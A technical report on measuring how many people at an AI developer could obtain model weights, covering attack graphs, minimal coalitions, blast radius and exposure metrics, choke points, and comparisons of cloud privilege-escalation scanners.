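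This test is still fast. According to *On the complexity of strongly connected components in directed hypergraphs* (2011), finding everything one node can reach takes linear time in the size of the hypergraph, although finding groups of mutually reachable nodes is harder than in an ordinary graph. The effective count doesn't require finding the shortest route, which is easy in ordinary graphs but NP-hard in hypergraphs, according to *On the Complexity of Hyperpath and Minimal Separator Enumeration in Directed Hypergraphs* (2025).

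The backward search is no longer enough on its own, because it doesn't check whether the same person can both copy the files and use the key. It is still a good first step, because treating every AND as an OR can only add people to the result, so nobody outside the 144 can obtain the weights alone. The analyst can then run the forward test on those 144 people and drop the nine who fail it.

Joint conditions also make it important to link accounts to people before the search. Suppose an engineer's ordinary account can copy the encrypted files and her administrator account can use the key. Neither account can obtain the weights by itself, so a program that tests accounts before grouping them by owner will miss her. The forward test will find her if she has her own node with edges to both accounts.

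Requiring a second permission gives little protection if most people who have the first also have the second. Kazdagli and colleagues modeled one kind of ransomware attack that requires permission to write to a storage folder and permission to create an encryption key. Nearly all of the 14 organizations had at least one user who could carry it out. Write permission is common, and companies often grant the key permission by accident when they give someone blanket access to the key service.

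People can also collect the two permissions one after the other. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe this gap in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, using the example of a purchasing system. Bob orders some goods, loses his permission to place orders and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. Similarly, a storage administrator could keep a copy of the encrypted weights and later move to a team that manages the keys. The graph would not show him with both permissions on any day, so the analyst would also have to look at past access.

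Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms*, used hypergraphs to make privilege analysis faster. Their simulation generated artificial policies in the style of Amazon's cloud, with 200 to 4,000 users, 20 to 400 roles and 100 to 2,000 resources. Each user had one to five roles, and each role had one to ten permissions. They compared three ways of representing these policies: a dense graph of user and resource attributes, a sparser graph that arranges users and resources in hierarchies, and a hypergraph version of the hierarchies. At the largest size, detecting problematic privileges took 1.2 seconds with the attribute graph, 0.45 seconds with the hierarchies and 0.12 seconds with the hypergraph. The hypergraph took longer to build than the hierarchies because it had 252,000 hyperedges, compared with about 4,000 ordinary edges.

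These timings don't show how fast a program could handle joint conditions. The hyperedges in the simulation are plain sets of related nodes, such as a role, a type of resource and a policy, labeled with the operations they permit. They have no tail or head, so they can't express the rule that a person needs both the files and the key. The hypergraph's advantage also depends on the task. Sitharaman and colleagues estimate that the time for the hierarchies grows with the square of the system's size, because their program checks every user-resource pair. A count of weight access has only a few targets, so one backward search through the hierarchies would be enough.

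All three methods also took longer in a separate case with only 250 users (4.2, 1.1 and 0.3 seconds) than they did with 4,000, and Sitharaman and colleagues don't explain why. They report that the time for the attribute graph grows with roughly the cube of the system's size. At that rate, 4.2 seconds for 250 users would become more than four hours for 4,000. Because of this mismatch, and because they only sketch their proofs, their figures are weak evidence of how the methods would perform at a real company.

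### Counting coalitions

Some steps require two people, as when a second engineer must approve every change to the pipeline's code. If the 900-person developer adopts this rule, the 60 pipeline engineers can no longer use that route by themselves. Twenty of them can still obtain the weights by submitting jobs, but the other 40 need a partner. The number of people who can act alone falls from 135 to 95: the 85 job submitters, the four administrators and the six help-desk workers.

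Leaving out the 40 engineers would be misleading, because any two of them can still obtain the weights together. The analyst can instead report coalition size, the number of people who must act together to obtain the weights by a given route. Only minimal coalitions, which would fail if any member dropped out, should count. Otherwise all 900 employees would count, because any of them could pair up with one of the 95 who can act alone. The example has 95 minimal coalitions of one person and 780 of two (40 × 39 / 2). A pair made up of one of the 40 engineers and one of the 20 is not minimal, because the second person can obtain the weights alone.

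Altogether, 135 people belong to a minimal coalition of at most two. The approval rule has made theft harder for 40 people, but it hasn't reduced the number who could take part with at most one accomplice.

The figure of 135 assumes that everyone who can use the key can also copy the files. If three more employees could use the key but not copy the files, each could team up with any of the nine storage administrators. That would add 27 pairs and twelve people.

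| Rules at the invented developer | People who can act alone | People in a minimal coalition of at most two |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed for pipeline changes | 135 | 135 |
| A second engineer must approve | 95 | 135 |
| A second engineer must approve, and three more employees can use only the key | 95 | 147 |

To test a pair, the analyst adds an artificial node with edges to both people and runs the forward test from it. The program has to apply the approval rule to accounts, because the pipeline checks accounts rather than the people using them. An engineer with two accounts might be able to approve her own change, and so might anyone who could take over a colleague's account. Such a person counts as able to act alone, even though two names would appear in the approval log.

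### Why the smallest coalition is hard to find

The simplest way to find coalitions is to try every possible group, but the number of groups grows very quickly with group size. Among 900 employees there are about 400,000 pairs, 121 million groups of three and nearly five trillion groups of five.

Li and colleagues studied a simpler version of this problem, in which each user has a fixed set of permissions and a task requires every permission on a list. They wanted to check policies that require at least k users to cooperate to complete the task. The military and the banking industry have long used such policies, known as the two-man rule. In one example, a company wants at least three people to take part in every purchase, which requires permissions to order goods, record the invoice, confirm delivery and authorize payment. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm delivery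 and authorize payment. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can record the invoice and place the order. Together they can complete a purchase without a third person.

Li and colleagues proved that checking such a policy is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once someone has named the users involved, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every large case. Their proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item on a list. If each item is a permission and each set holds one user's permissions, the smallest choice of sets is also the smallest coalition that can complete the task. A program that always found the smallest coalition quickly would therefore solve set cover quickly too, which nobody knows how to do. Kazdagli and colleagues also use set cover in their proof about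 the attack with the fewest steps.

Small coalitions are much easier to check, because the running time grows exponentially only with the size of the coalition. To find out whether anyone can complete the task alone, a program checks each user's permissions in turn. For pairs at the invented developer, it can leave out the 95 people who can do it alone and test the remaining 805, who form about 324,000 pairs. Each test requires a search, because two people in an attack graph may gain further permissions along the way, but the total work is still manageable.

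Shortcuts that are safe when searching for individual attackers can miss pairs who could attack together. When a cloud account was too large for their solver, Kazdagli and colleagues divided its users into separate groups and analyzed each group with everything its members could reach. This doesn't exclude anyone who can attack alone, but an analyst who used it to search for pairs would miss every pair whose members were in different groups.

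A company might try to avoid the calculation by forbidding certain combinations of roles, such as being a storage administrator and also having a role that uses the key. A program can quickly check whether everyone's roles comply with such rules. But Li and colleagues proved that checking whether the rules achieve their purpose is also coNP-complete, even if each rule forbids only one pair of roles and the aim is just to stop people from acting alone. They point out that an analyst can translate the second check into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs handle well in practice.

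### Conspiracy in the take-grant model

Finding the smallest coalition is much easier in the take-grant model, where subjects pass rights to one another. Snyder called such a coalition a conspiracy and measured its size by the number of subjects who must apply at least one of the model's rules. A subject is not a conspirator if others take its rights and it applies no rule itself. Earlier work had produced only a lower bound on the number of conspirators, and for one family of graphs that bound was zero no matter how many conspirators the theft required.

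Snyder's method starts with what each subject can do alone. A subject's access set contains the subject itself and two kinds of node:

- nodes from which it can take rights, by following a chain of "take" edges
- nodes to which it can pass rights, by following a chain of zero or more "take" edges and then one "grant" edge.

Two subjects can cooperate directly if their access sets overlap at a node to which one can grant rights and from which the other can take them. Suppose Sam can read the weights and can grant rights to a shared folder, while Rita can take rights from that folder. Sam grants the folder his right to read the weights, and Rita takes it, so two conspirators are enough. If both could only grant rights to the folder, or both could only take rights from it, they couldn't use it to transfer the right. If they had the same kind of access to a third subject, Tom, he could pass the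 right from one to the other, but he would have to act himself and would therefore be a third conspirator.

The next step is to draw a conspiracy graph, with a node for each subject and an edge between every two who can cooperate directly. A conspiracy links someone who has the right, or can take it from a holder, to the person who wants it, or someone who can pass it to them. Snyder proved that the smallest number of conspirators equals the number of subjects on the shortest path between these two ends, counting both ends.

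A shortest path is enough because each right moves along a chain, so each conspirator only needs to connect to the next. The purchasing task in Li and colleagues' example is harder because it requires four permissions, and the analyst has to find people whose permissions together include all four. Encryption and approval rules also require several things together, so Snyder's method doesn't cover them, but it would work for a part of the attack graph where people only pass rights along.

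Finding the shortest path takes linear time once the conspiracy graph exists. Building that graph takes about n² steps for n subjects, because the method compares every subject with every other. For 900 people, that is about 810,000 steps, which a computer can do quickly. Snyder left open whether a faster method exists.

Snyder also left open how to work out, after a theft, who must have taken part. Conspirators can delete the rights they used, just as Dana could remove herself from the "weight readers" group after copying the files. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extended the analysis from rights to the flow of information, and used the number of people a theft requires to narrow down who could have taken part. If the weights leaked from the invented developer under the approval rule, investigators who assumed at most two thieves would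 start with 95 individuals and 780 pairs as suspects.

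## Blast radius and exposure measures

After a break-in, an analyst can use an attack graph to find what the thief can reach, by following its edges forward from the stolen account. The analyst can also use the graph before any break-in to count the people who could reach the weights, by following the edges backward from the weights.

### Forward from an account, backward from the weights

Blast radius is the set of resources that someone can reach after taking over one principal. To find it, the analyst starts at that principal and follows the edges forward. If R is the set of all resources, then:

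blast radius of v = {r ∈ R : v ⇝ r}

Exposure is the share of all principals that can reach a given resource. The analyst finds it by starting at the resource and following the edges backward, as when finding the effective count.

One table could hold both measures, with a row for each principal, a column for each resource, and a mark wherever the principal has a path to the resource. A principal's blast radius is the set of resources marked in its row. The effective count is the number of marks in the column for the weights, if that column covers every weight store.

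In the 900-person example, a help-desk worker and a job submitter each add one mark to the weights column, but their rows may look very different. The help-desk worker can take over a directory administrator's account. If directory administrators can edit every group in the company, she can also reach the payroll, the email system and the legal files. The job submitter may reach little besides the training data and the weights. A payroll administrator could have marks in many columns but none for the weights.

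The rows help an incident team decide what to lock first when a thief has taken an account, and show which accounts need the strongest login protection. The column shows how many people the company must trust with its weights. Improving one may do little for the other. For example, barring the directory administrators from the payroll groups would shrink the blast radii of ten people (four administrators and six help-desk workers) but leave the effective count at 135.

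Vendors use slightly different terms. Microsoft's *Review attack paths* uses "blast radius" for how compromising one asset could affect others. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* calls the forward measure "impact" and counts the principals that an attacker could go on to compromise, which leaves out resources such as files. SpecterOps' *Graph view* advises customers to start with weaknesses that have both high exposure and high impact. That makes sense for protecting a whole network, but it could mislead a developer worried about its weights. The scheduler in the example leads to only one machine identity, so its impact may be small, yet more people can reach the weights through it than by any other route.

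### Exposure, excess and the gap ratio

Let P be everyone who works at the company, E the people with effective access and A the people on the authorized list. Three measures compare these sets:

exposure = |E| / |P| = 135 / 900 = 15%

excess = |E \ A| = 123

gap ratio = |E| / |A| = 135 / 12 = 11.25

The expression E \ A means the people in E who are not in A.

Exposure allows comparisons between companies of different sizes, but the chance of a leak depends on the number of people who can copy the weights, not their share of the staff. If the developer hired 900 salespeople with no way to obtain the weights, its exposure would fall to 7.5 percent, but 135 people could still take a copy. In a company of 9,000, an exposure of 15 percent would mean that 1,350 people could.

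The excess is the number of people who could obtain the weights without approval to read them. The analyst has to compare the names of those who could obtain the weights with the names of those approved, because subtracting one total from the other can give the wrong number. For example, under RAND's proposed limit on output, 50 approved researchers might have no way to take a copy. If 50 unapproved people did have a way, subtraction would give zero, but the excess would be 50.

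A company can also eliminate its excess by adding all 123 people to the list. The gap ratio would then fall to 1, but the exposure would stay at 15 percent and nobody would lose access. If the company instead took six of the twelve researchers off the list but still let them submit jobs, the effective count would stay at 135 and the gap ratio would double to 22.5. The ratio is a good test of whether the authorized list reliably shows who can get the weights, but a poor measure of risk, because it can change a great deal while the same people keep their access.

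Mixing people and machines makes the ratio harder to interpret. In the example, five machine identities have effective access and three are on the list, a ratio of about 1.7. Pooling them with the people gives 140 / 15, or about 9.3, which describes neither group. SpecterOps' *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management* (2022) defines exposure as a percentage of users and computers together, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with the 15 percent here.

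BloodHound's exposure count is closer to the excess, because SpecterOps counts only principals outside the protected zone, the set of identities and resources the customer has marked as sensitive. If the zone contained the weight store and the approved readers, BloodHound would count 123 people. If the company also moved its four directory administrators into the zone, the count would drop to 119, even though no one's permissions had changed. A published exposure count therefore needs to be accompanied by a list of what the zone contains.

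### Weighting paths by length and difficulty

All these measures treat someone one step from the weights the same as someone ten steps away. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) suggests ranking identities by their distance from critical assets and by how easily an attacker could compromise them. The simplest way to use distance is to ignore paths longer than a certain length.

In the example, the twelve researchers and four administrators are two steps from the store, and the other 119 people are three steps away. A limit of two steps gives a count of 16, and a limit of three gives 135. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. If she leaves out the scheduler and draws an edge straight from each job submitter to the training identity, another 73 people come within two steps and the count rises to 89, even though nothing at the company has changed.

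A more gradual method gives people less weight as their paths get longer. If each step after the second halves a person's weight, the weighted count is 16 + 119/2, or 75.5. This avoids a sudden jump at the limit, but nobody can check 75.5 against a list of names, and the one-half weighting is arbitrary.

The analyst could instead give each edge a weight, such as the hours of work it would take, and count everyone whose path with the lowest total weight falls within a set limit. Researchers have tried this for decades. Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, credit Dacier and Ortalo with early work that estimated the average time and effort an attacker would need. They used a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves at random from one state to another. Their method required a separate graph of the possible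 stages of an attack, which could become too large to build.

Counting paths instead of people makes matters worse, because the number of paths can grow very quickly. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Maturity Model* lists path count among the indicators that a company's teams should share, and estimates that a large enterprise can have well over ten million potential paths. SpecterOps illustrates the growth with cities that all have roads to one another, where the number of routes that visit every city once rises from six for three cities to 3,628,800 for ten.

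The same thing can happen at a help desk. The six workers in the example can each reset the credentials of four administrators, which gives 24 paths to the weights. If the workers could also reset one another's credentials, a path could pass through any number of them, in any order, before reaching an administrator. There would then be 7,824 paths that don't repeat a person, but still only ten people on them.

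### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

Another way to weight paths is to estimate the chance that an attacker would succeed at each step. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) distinguishes scores for individual weaknesses from a cumulative score for the whole network, which has to account for how the weaknesses combine. Multiplying the chances along each path and then treating the paths as independent may not account for this correctly.

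Homer and colleagues show how much treating attack paths as independent can overstate an attacker's chance of success. In their example, an attacker must first exploit one software flaw and can then try five others, any of which leads to the target. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of the five works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent, but the attacker can try them only if the first attempt succeeds, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.97, or about 48 percent. Treating the five paths as independent gives each a 25 percent chance and yields 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent, because it counts the first step as five separate attempts.

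Multiplying probabilities can also understate the risk. Suppose an attack requires exploiting the same flaw on two machines, with a 60 percent chance of success on the first. An attacker who succeeds once will very likely succeed again, so Homer and colleagues put the chance of exploiting both close to 60 percent, rather than the 36 percent that multiplying gives.

When attack paths share a step, the algorithm calculates the result once assuming the step succeeds and once assuming it fails, then weights the two results by the probability of each case. It can do this only for links that appear in the graph. In a test on a department's network at Kansas State University, one server with 67 vulnerabilities, 62 of them in Firefox, scored 0.99, and another with four scored 0.89. Most machines had at least a dozen attack paths, which pushed their scores close to 1. The system administrator objected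 that ten flaws in one program are less dangerous than ten flaws in ten programs, because an attacker who can't break into the program gains little from its other flaws.

Many people's access to model weights can also depend on the same uncertain fact. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the scheduler lets people's code send the weights out, and 53 people have no other route. The expected count is 108.5, but the true count is either 135 or 82, since the route works for all 53 or for none of them. Reporting both figures, and that the scheduler's behavior determines which is correct, is more useful than reporting the average.

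Good starting probabilities are also hard to find. Homer and colleagues concede that accurate ones are virtually impossible to obtain, so they use estimates based on a public scoring system for software flaws. That system doesn't rate a help desk's power to reset passwords. An insider's permission also usually works every time she uses it, so the uncertainty is about whether she would choose to use it.

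### AI systems and long attack chains

Tests of AI systems have weakened the case for ignoring long paths, which is that few attackers would finish them because each extra step takes time and skill. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced simulated networks for measuring how well frontier AI systems carry out realistic attacks without human help. The systems completed a meaningful share of the tasks, including some that required breaking into a network and then extending their control inside it, but they were not yet reliable from start to finish.

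These tests show that software can carry out several linked steps of an attack, so a limit on path length that assumes a tired or inexperienced human attacker may exclude paths that an AI system could complete. The tests did not involve stealing model weights, and they don't give a probability that an analyst could assign to a path.

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, argued in *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026) that AI can make a company less safe without creating any new attack paths. A flaw in a popular program exists at every company that runs it, so AI systems that find such flaws give attackers more places to start. Where an attacker can go next depends on each company's permissions. Atkinson concluded that defenders should treat any reachable path to something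 valuable as more likely to be used. He offered no measurements, but his reasoning is sound as long as AI does make break-ins easier.

An analyst can keep the information about length and still count everyone. In the example, she would report 16 people within two steps and 119 at three, for a total of 135.

### Choke points and route removal

A company that wants to lower its count has to decide which routes to close first. Security vendors recommend starting with choke points, but they define the term differently. Microsoft uses it for an asset that several attack paths pass through, a node in the attack graph, while SpecterOps uses it for a privilege or user behavior that connects the rest of the network to the protected zone, an edge.

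A node is a dominator of a person's access if every path from that person to the weights passes through it, so removing the node takes away their access. This is stricter than being a choke point, which many paths may pass through even if everyone has another route. Homer and colleagues use dominators the same way in their probability calculation, where a step can't succeed if one of its dominators has failed.

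In the example, the scheduler dominates access for 53 people, the build pipeline for 40, and the approved group for ten (the administrators and the help desk). The other 32 people (the twelve researchers and the 20 pipeline engineers who can also submit jobs) each have two separate routes, so they keep their access if only one is closed.

Those 20 engineers explain why the effects of two changes don't add up. Suppose the company can require a second engineer to approve pipeline changes, stop the scheduler from letting the weights out, or do both:

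| Change | People who lose the ability to act alone | People who can still act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule only | 40 | 95 |
| Scheduler route closed only | 53 | 82 |
| Both | 113 | 22 |

The approval rule alone removes access for 40 people, and closing the scheduler route alone removes it for 53. Together they remove it for 113 people rather than 93, because the 20 engineers lose access only when both routes close. Whichever change comes second therefore appears to achieve more than it would have alone. Closing the scheduler route removes 73 people if the approval rule is already in place, and the approval rule removes 60 if the scheduler route is already closed. After both changes, the 60 pipeline engineers could still take the weights in pairs, so the company should report coalition size alongside the count of 22.

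Two changes together can also remove fewer people than the sum of their separate effects. Taking away the help desk's power to reset administrators' credentials removes six people from the count. Taking away the administrators' power to edit the group removes ten, including the same six. Doing both still removes ten, because the two changes cut the same path in different places.

Ranking changes one at a time can therefore lead a company to reject a useful change. If all 60 pipeline engineers could also submit jobs, the approval rule alone would remove nobody and would rank last, even though the company would still need it to get the count down to 22.

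In BloodHound, SpecterOps counts everyone upstream of a choke point as part of its exposure, even people who have another route. The scheduler in the example therefore has an exposure of 73 unlisted people, but closing it removes only 53. Exposure is the maximum number of people that closing a single route could remove.

Where a company closes a route also affects what else it protects. In a small example network, Homer and colleagues calculated a 47 percent chance that an attacker would compromise the database. Fixing the flaw on employees' workstations cut this to 12 percent, and so did blocking the workstations from connecting to the database. The fix also reduced the workstations' own chance of compromise to zero, while the block left it at 74 percent.

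To cut off everyone who isn't on the list, an analyst can look for a minimum cut, the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from those people to the weights. Standard programs find one quickly in an ordinary graph. The minimum cut in the example has three edges: the read permissions held by the approved group, the training identity and the serving identity. Removing them would also stop the company from training or serving its models.

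The analyst can have the program exclude edges the company needs to keep from the cut. If these include the three read permissions, the pipeline's control of the serving identity and the scheduler's control of the training identity, the smallest cut grows to 137 edges, with 60 from engineers to the pipeline, 73 from unlisted job submitters to the scheduler and four from administrators to the group. But a single approval rule covers all 60 pipeline edges, so the company wouldn't have to deal with the edges one by one.

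Counting changes therefore makes more sense than counting edges, although it makes the problem harder. Each possible change breaks certain paths, and finding the fewest changes that together break every path is the set cover problem again. Homer and colleagues describe earlier work by Homer and Ou that gave each change a penalty and used a satisfiability solver to choose among them. A company considering only a dozen changes can run a backward search for each of the 4,096 combinations.

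### Estimating blast radius in large graphs

Finding the effective count takes one backward search, but measuring every principal's blast radius could take a separate forward search from each principal. For the largest organization in Kazdagli and colleagues' study, that would mean about 65,000 searches of up to 12 million edges each, or nearly 800 billion edges in total.

Edith Cohen published a much faster way to estimate these sizes in 1997, in *Size-estimation framework with applications to transitive closure and reachability*. Cohen's *Method and apparatus for estimating transitive closure and reachability* illustrates the method with a database of people and their parents and children. To estimate how many descendants each person has, the program gives everyone a random number between 0 and 1, called a rank, and finds the lowest rank among each person's descendants. Someone with many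 descendants will probably have at least one with a very low rank.

The same method works for an attack graph:

1. Give every node a random rank between 0 and 1.
2. Start at the node with the lowest rank, search backward, and record that rank at every node that can reach it.
3. Move to the next-lowest rank and do the same, but stop wherever a node already has a recorded rank.
4. Continue until every node has one.
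5. Repeat the whole process with new random ranks, and average the results for each node.

The program can stop at a node that already has a recorded rank because every node that can reach it has a recorded rank too. Each round therefore follows each edge at most once. With 100 rounds, the program would need about 1.2 billion steps for the organization with 12 million permissions, instead of nearly 800 billion.

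To turn the average into a size, suppose a principal can reach s nodes. The chance that all s ranks are above some number t is (1 − t)ˢ. Adding up this chance over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the expected lowest rank, 1/(s + 1). Marino, in *Sketches and Probabilistic Counting*, rearranges the formula to get the size:

s = 1 / (expected lowest rank) − 1

If a principal's lowest rank averages 0.01, it can reach about 99 nodes.

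The estimate's typical error after k rounds is roughly 1/√k, so 100 rounds give an error of about 10 percent, and halving that takes 400 rounds. In *Better size estimation for sparse matrix products*, Amossen, Campagna and Pagh (2010) showed how to avoid this extra computation when the required accuracy isn't too high, but for a simpler problem, equivalent to counting the pairs of nodes joined by a path of exactly two steps.

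Cohen's method can also account for value and distance. The analyst can make important resources count for more by drawing their ranks from a distribution that tends to produce lower numbers. The program then estimates the total value a principal can reach, so a store of model weights could count for more than a meeting calendar. Another version keeps a short list for each node and estimates how much that node can reach within any chosen distance. An incident team could use it to estimate how much a thief might reach in two steps and in five.

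The method relies on backward searches, so it doesn't handle steps that require two permissions together. An analyst also shouldn't use it for the effective count, because a 10 percent error on 135 people is 13 or 14 people, and one backward search gives the exact number for about the same work as a single round of sampling.

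## Why a count can be too high or too low

A backward search gives the exact number of people who have a path to the weights in the attack graph, but the graph may be wrong. The count is too low if the graph lacks a route that exists, and too high if it contains a route that would fail in practice. The two errors can also cancel out. For example, a count of 135 might leave out 20 people who could get the weights and include 20 who couldn't.

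### Routes the graph leaves out

The search starts from the weight stores the analyst lists, so it misses people who can reach only a forgotten copy, such as a checkpoint left over from training. RAND cites similar losses in other organizations: attackers took data on Uber's users from backups in a less secure system, and a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people.

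An analyst can also leave out a whole system. If the analyst studying the 900-person developer collected records from the cloud accounts and the company directory but not from the code-hosting service, the build pipeline would appear to have no users. The count would fall from 135 to 95, because 40 of the pipeline engineers have no other route to the weights.

Credentials are often stored in places that permission records don't reveal. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), on a catalog of attack routes in Amazon's cloud, gives the example of permission to list a company's cloud functions, small programs that run on demand. The permission looks harmless, but developers often store passwords and keys in the functions' settings, which anyone with the permission can read. The catalog doesn't yet include routes of this type. To find them, an analyst has to search the contents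 of files and settings as well as the permissions on them. RAND reports that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token covered more files than intended. The data included passwords and keys in backups of employees' computers.

Some routes involve no permission at all. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and many of them would never appear in an access graph:

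- Physical access: attackers posing as night janitors at a London bank installed devices that recorded what employees typed.
- Software flaws: a flaw that researchers revealed in January 2024 let one program read what another had left in a graphics processor's memory, which might include model weights.
- Suppliers: hackers who broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, gained access to 366 companies through it. They had entered Okta through one of its own suppliers.

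The analyst can add some missing edges by hand, such as those from people with a key to the server room, but not those from cloud staff the developer can't identify. The analyst also can't add edges for flaws that nobody has found, and RAND assumes that attackers have methods still unknown to security experts.

### Routes that fail in practice

Overcounts mostly come from ignoring rules that would block a route to the weights. In Amazon's cloud, according to *SkyEye* (2025), what an identity may do depends on five layers: policies attached to the identity, policies attached to the resource, limits set for the whole organization, a ceiling on what the identity's own policies can grant, and the credentials of the current session. A program that reads only the first layer will count people whom the other layers block.

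Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* compared four free programs in 2021 and found gaps of this kind in all of them. One program, AWSPX, ignored deny rules altogether, and only PMapper took organization-wide limits into account. None of the four could fully evaluate conditions, which restrict when a permission applies. A condition might allow requests only from a certain internet address, and the policy alone doesn't show where a request will come from. An employee in the office might meet that condition while a thief abroad with her password would not, so the same edge could belong in the insider count but not the stolen-identity count.

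A single shortcut can cause errors in both directions. A third program, Cloudsplaining, examined each policy separately, so it missed people who got one necessary permission from one policy and the other from a second, which lowered its count. It also overlooked deny rules in a different policy from the permission they blocked, which raised its count.

Other routes fail because something they need doesn't exist. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of an engineer who is allowed to change the code of any cloud function. This doesn't help her if the company has no functions, if none of them runs under an identity with useful permissions, or if nothing ever starts the function she changed. To count her as having access to the weights, the function's identity must also be able to reach a weight store, and she must be able to get the output back.

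Dead accounts inflate the stolen-identity count but don't affect the insider count unless a current employee can use them. An account that nobody has used for months may still work. In the Azure data that Parisel studied, about 95 percent of permission profiles were dormant at any time, and the longest dormant spell lasted 81 of about 100 snapshots. The analyst should therefore remove only accounts that can no longer log in, and should still count anyone who can switch those accounts back on.

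### The TAC study

*TAC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of how results depend on edge rules. Its program, also called TAC, looks for privilege escalation, in which someone uses the permissions she has to gain others that nobody gave her. Hu and colleagues went through more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud, picked out those that could pass permissions from one identity to another, and sorted them into five categories.

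| Category | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Attaching a more powerful policy to one's own account | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Using a deployment service to give a cloud function a new role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Adding oneself to a group | 6 |
| Code execution | Changing the code that a cloud function runs | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Resetting another user's password | 7 |

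Each of the 219 templates specifies the type of identity that has the permissions, the type that can gain them, and the operations that make this possible. Dana's route fits the template "group, user, add user to group". TAC matches the templates to a company's records and applies them until applying them again changes nothing.

Hu and colleagues compared TAC with PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining on 533 tasks. Each task is a set of cloud permissions in which an attacker controls one identity and wants one permission. A language model wrote 500 of the tasks, and the researchers checked each of these by hand. Those 500 come from a larger collection whose configurations average 137 identities and 1,282 permissions. Another 31 are Bishop Fox's public scenarios, which average only two identities. The last two are real configurations from a cloud security startup, each with an escalation of at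 least five steps.

| Program | Missed, of 500 synthetic tasks | Missed, of 31 public tasks | Missed, of 2 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PMapper | 60 (12%) | 9 (29%) | 2 |
| Pacu | 100 (20%) | 10 (32%) | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 130 (26%) | 12 (39%) | 2 |

Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for short lists of known patterns (Pacu has 21) and don't follow chains of several steps. PMapper follows chains but has too few rules. The results on the public tasks are the easiest to trust, because they match the number of gaps Bishop Fox found in each of the three programs in 2021. However, Hu and colleagues list PMapper as covering no code execution or credential takeover, while Bishop Fox found that it recognized some routes of both kinds.

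TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the same team produced both its templates and the 500 synthetic tasks, using the same published attack techniques. A type of escalation missing from the templates would probably be missing from the tasks too. Two real configurations are too few to estimate how often TAC would miss an escalation at an actual company.

The study also provides no evidence about false alarms, because every task contains an escalation and the programs had no safe configuration on which to raise one. Hu and colleagues report that all four programs had perfect precision, meaning that every escalation they reported was real, and argue that each program reports a route only after confirming every step. Bishop Fox's findings contradict this for Pacu and Cloudsplaining, which list routes even when a required precondition is missing. TAC's published model has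 no deny rules or conditions, and Hu and colleagues don't explain how the program would handle them.

A second version of TAC missed many escalations in the synthetic set because its records were incomplete, even though its rules were good. It starts with only some of a company's identities and sends the company yes-or-no questions about their permissions, which the company may refuse to answer. (In the experiment, a simulator answered.) It missed 57 percent of the escalations with ten questions per task and 27 percent with 100. The full version missed none with the same templates, so the missing information accounts for these failures. A version that picked its questions at random missed more than 93 percent even with 100, so the choice of questions also matters. On the other sets, 20 questions were enough to find all 31 public escalations, and 60 were enough to find the two real ones.

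### How the rules change the number

A program that misses 12 percent of escalations in a test won't necessarily produce a count that is 12 percent too low. Many people can share one route, so a single missing rule can remove most of them. The 900-person developer shows how much the result can vary:

| Rules in the graph | People counted |
|---|---|
| Membership of the approved group | 12 |
| The above, plus editing the group | 16 |
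| The above, plus taking over credentials | 22 |
| The above, plus running code under another identity | 135 |

PMapper recognized the most routes in Bishop Fox's comparison, 22 of 31. It missed nine, including adding a user to a group and resetting an existing password, which are Dana's and Omar's routes. If the 900-person developer managed its groups and passwords in Amazon's cloud, that version of PMapper would have missed the four administrators and six help-desk workers.

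Lists of rules also go out of date. In 2018 a researcher described 21 ways to escalate privileges in Amazon's cloud. Bishop Fox's scenarios covered 31 by 2021, and Datadog Security Labs' catalog had 65 by December 2025. Datadog found that 27 of those 65 could not be detected by any of the free programs it evaluated. Amazon keeps adding services, and each one can create new ways to escalate privileges. So a developer's count could rise from one year to the next because the analyst learned new rules, even if nobody's permissions changed. The analyst should publish the version of the rules with the count, and rerun old records under new rules before claiming a trend.

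Published comparisons of these programs also need care. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, a post on a personal blog, tested five scanners on 57 routes and found that they detected between 7 and 93 percent of them. But 25 of the routes came from the catalog of one of the scanners, cloud-audit. Another scanner, Prowler, did best on the other 32.

### Access that changes over time

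Suppose an emergency role lets an engineer read the weights for four hours at a time. On the last day of the quarter, five engineers have the role switched on. Forty engineers, including those five, could have switched it on at any time in the quarter without asking anyone. Another twelve could do so in the first month but have since moved to other teams or left. These invented figures give three different counts:

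- The active count is 5, the number of people who have access at the moment of the snapshot.
- The eligible count is 40, the number who could give themselves access that day.
- The ever-reachable count is 52, the number who had a route at any time in the quarter.

The eligible count is the best guide to who could steal the weights now. The active count shows which sessions a thief could hijack at that moment. After a leak, investigators need the ever-reachable count, because someone who has lost access may still have a copy she made earlier.

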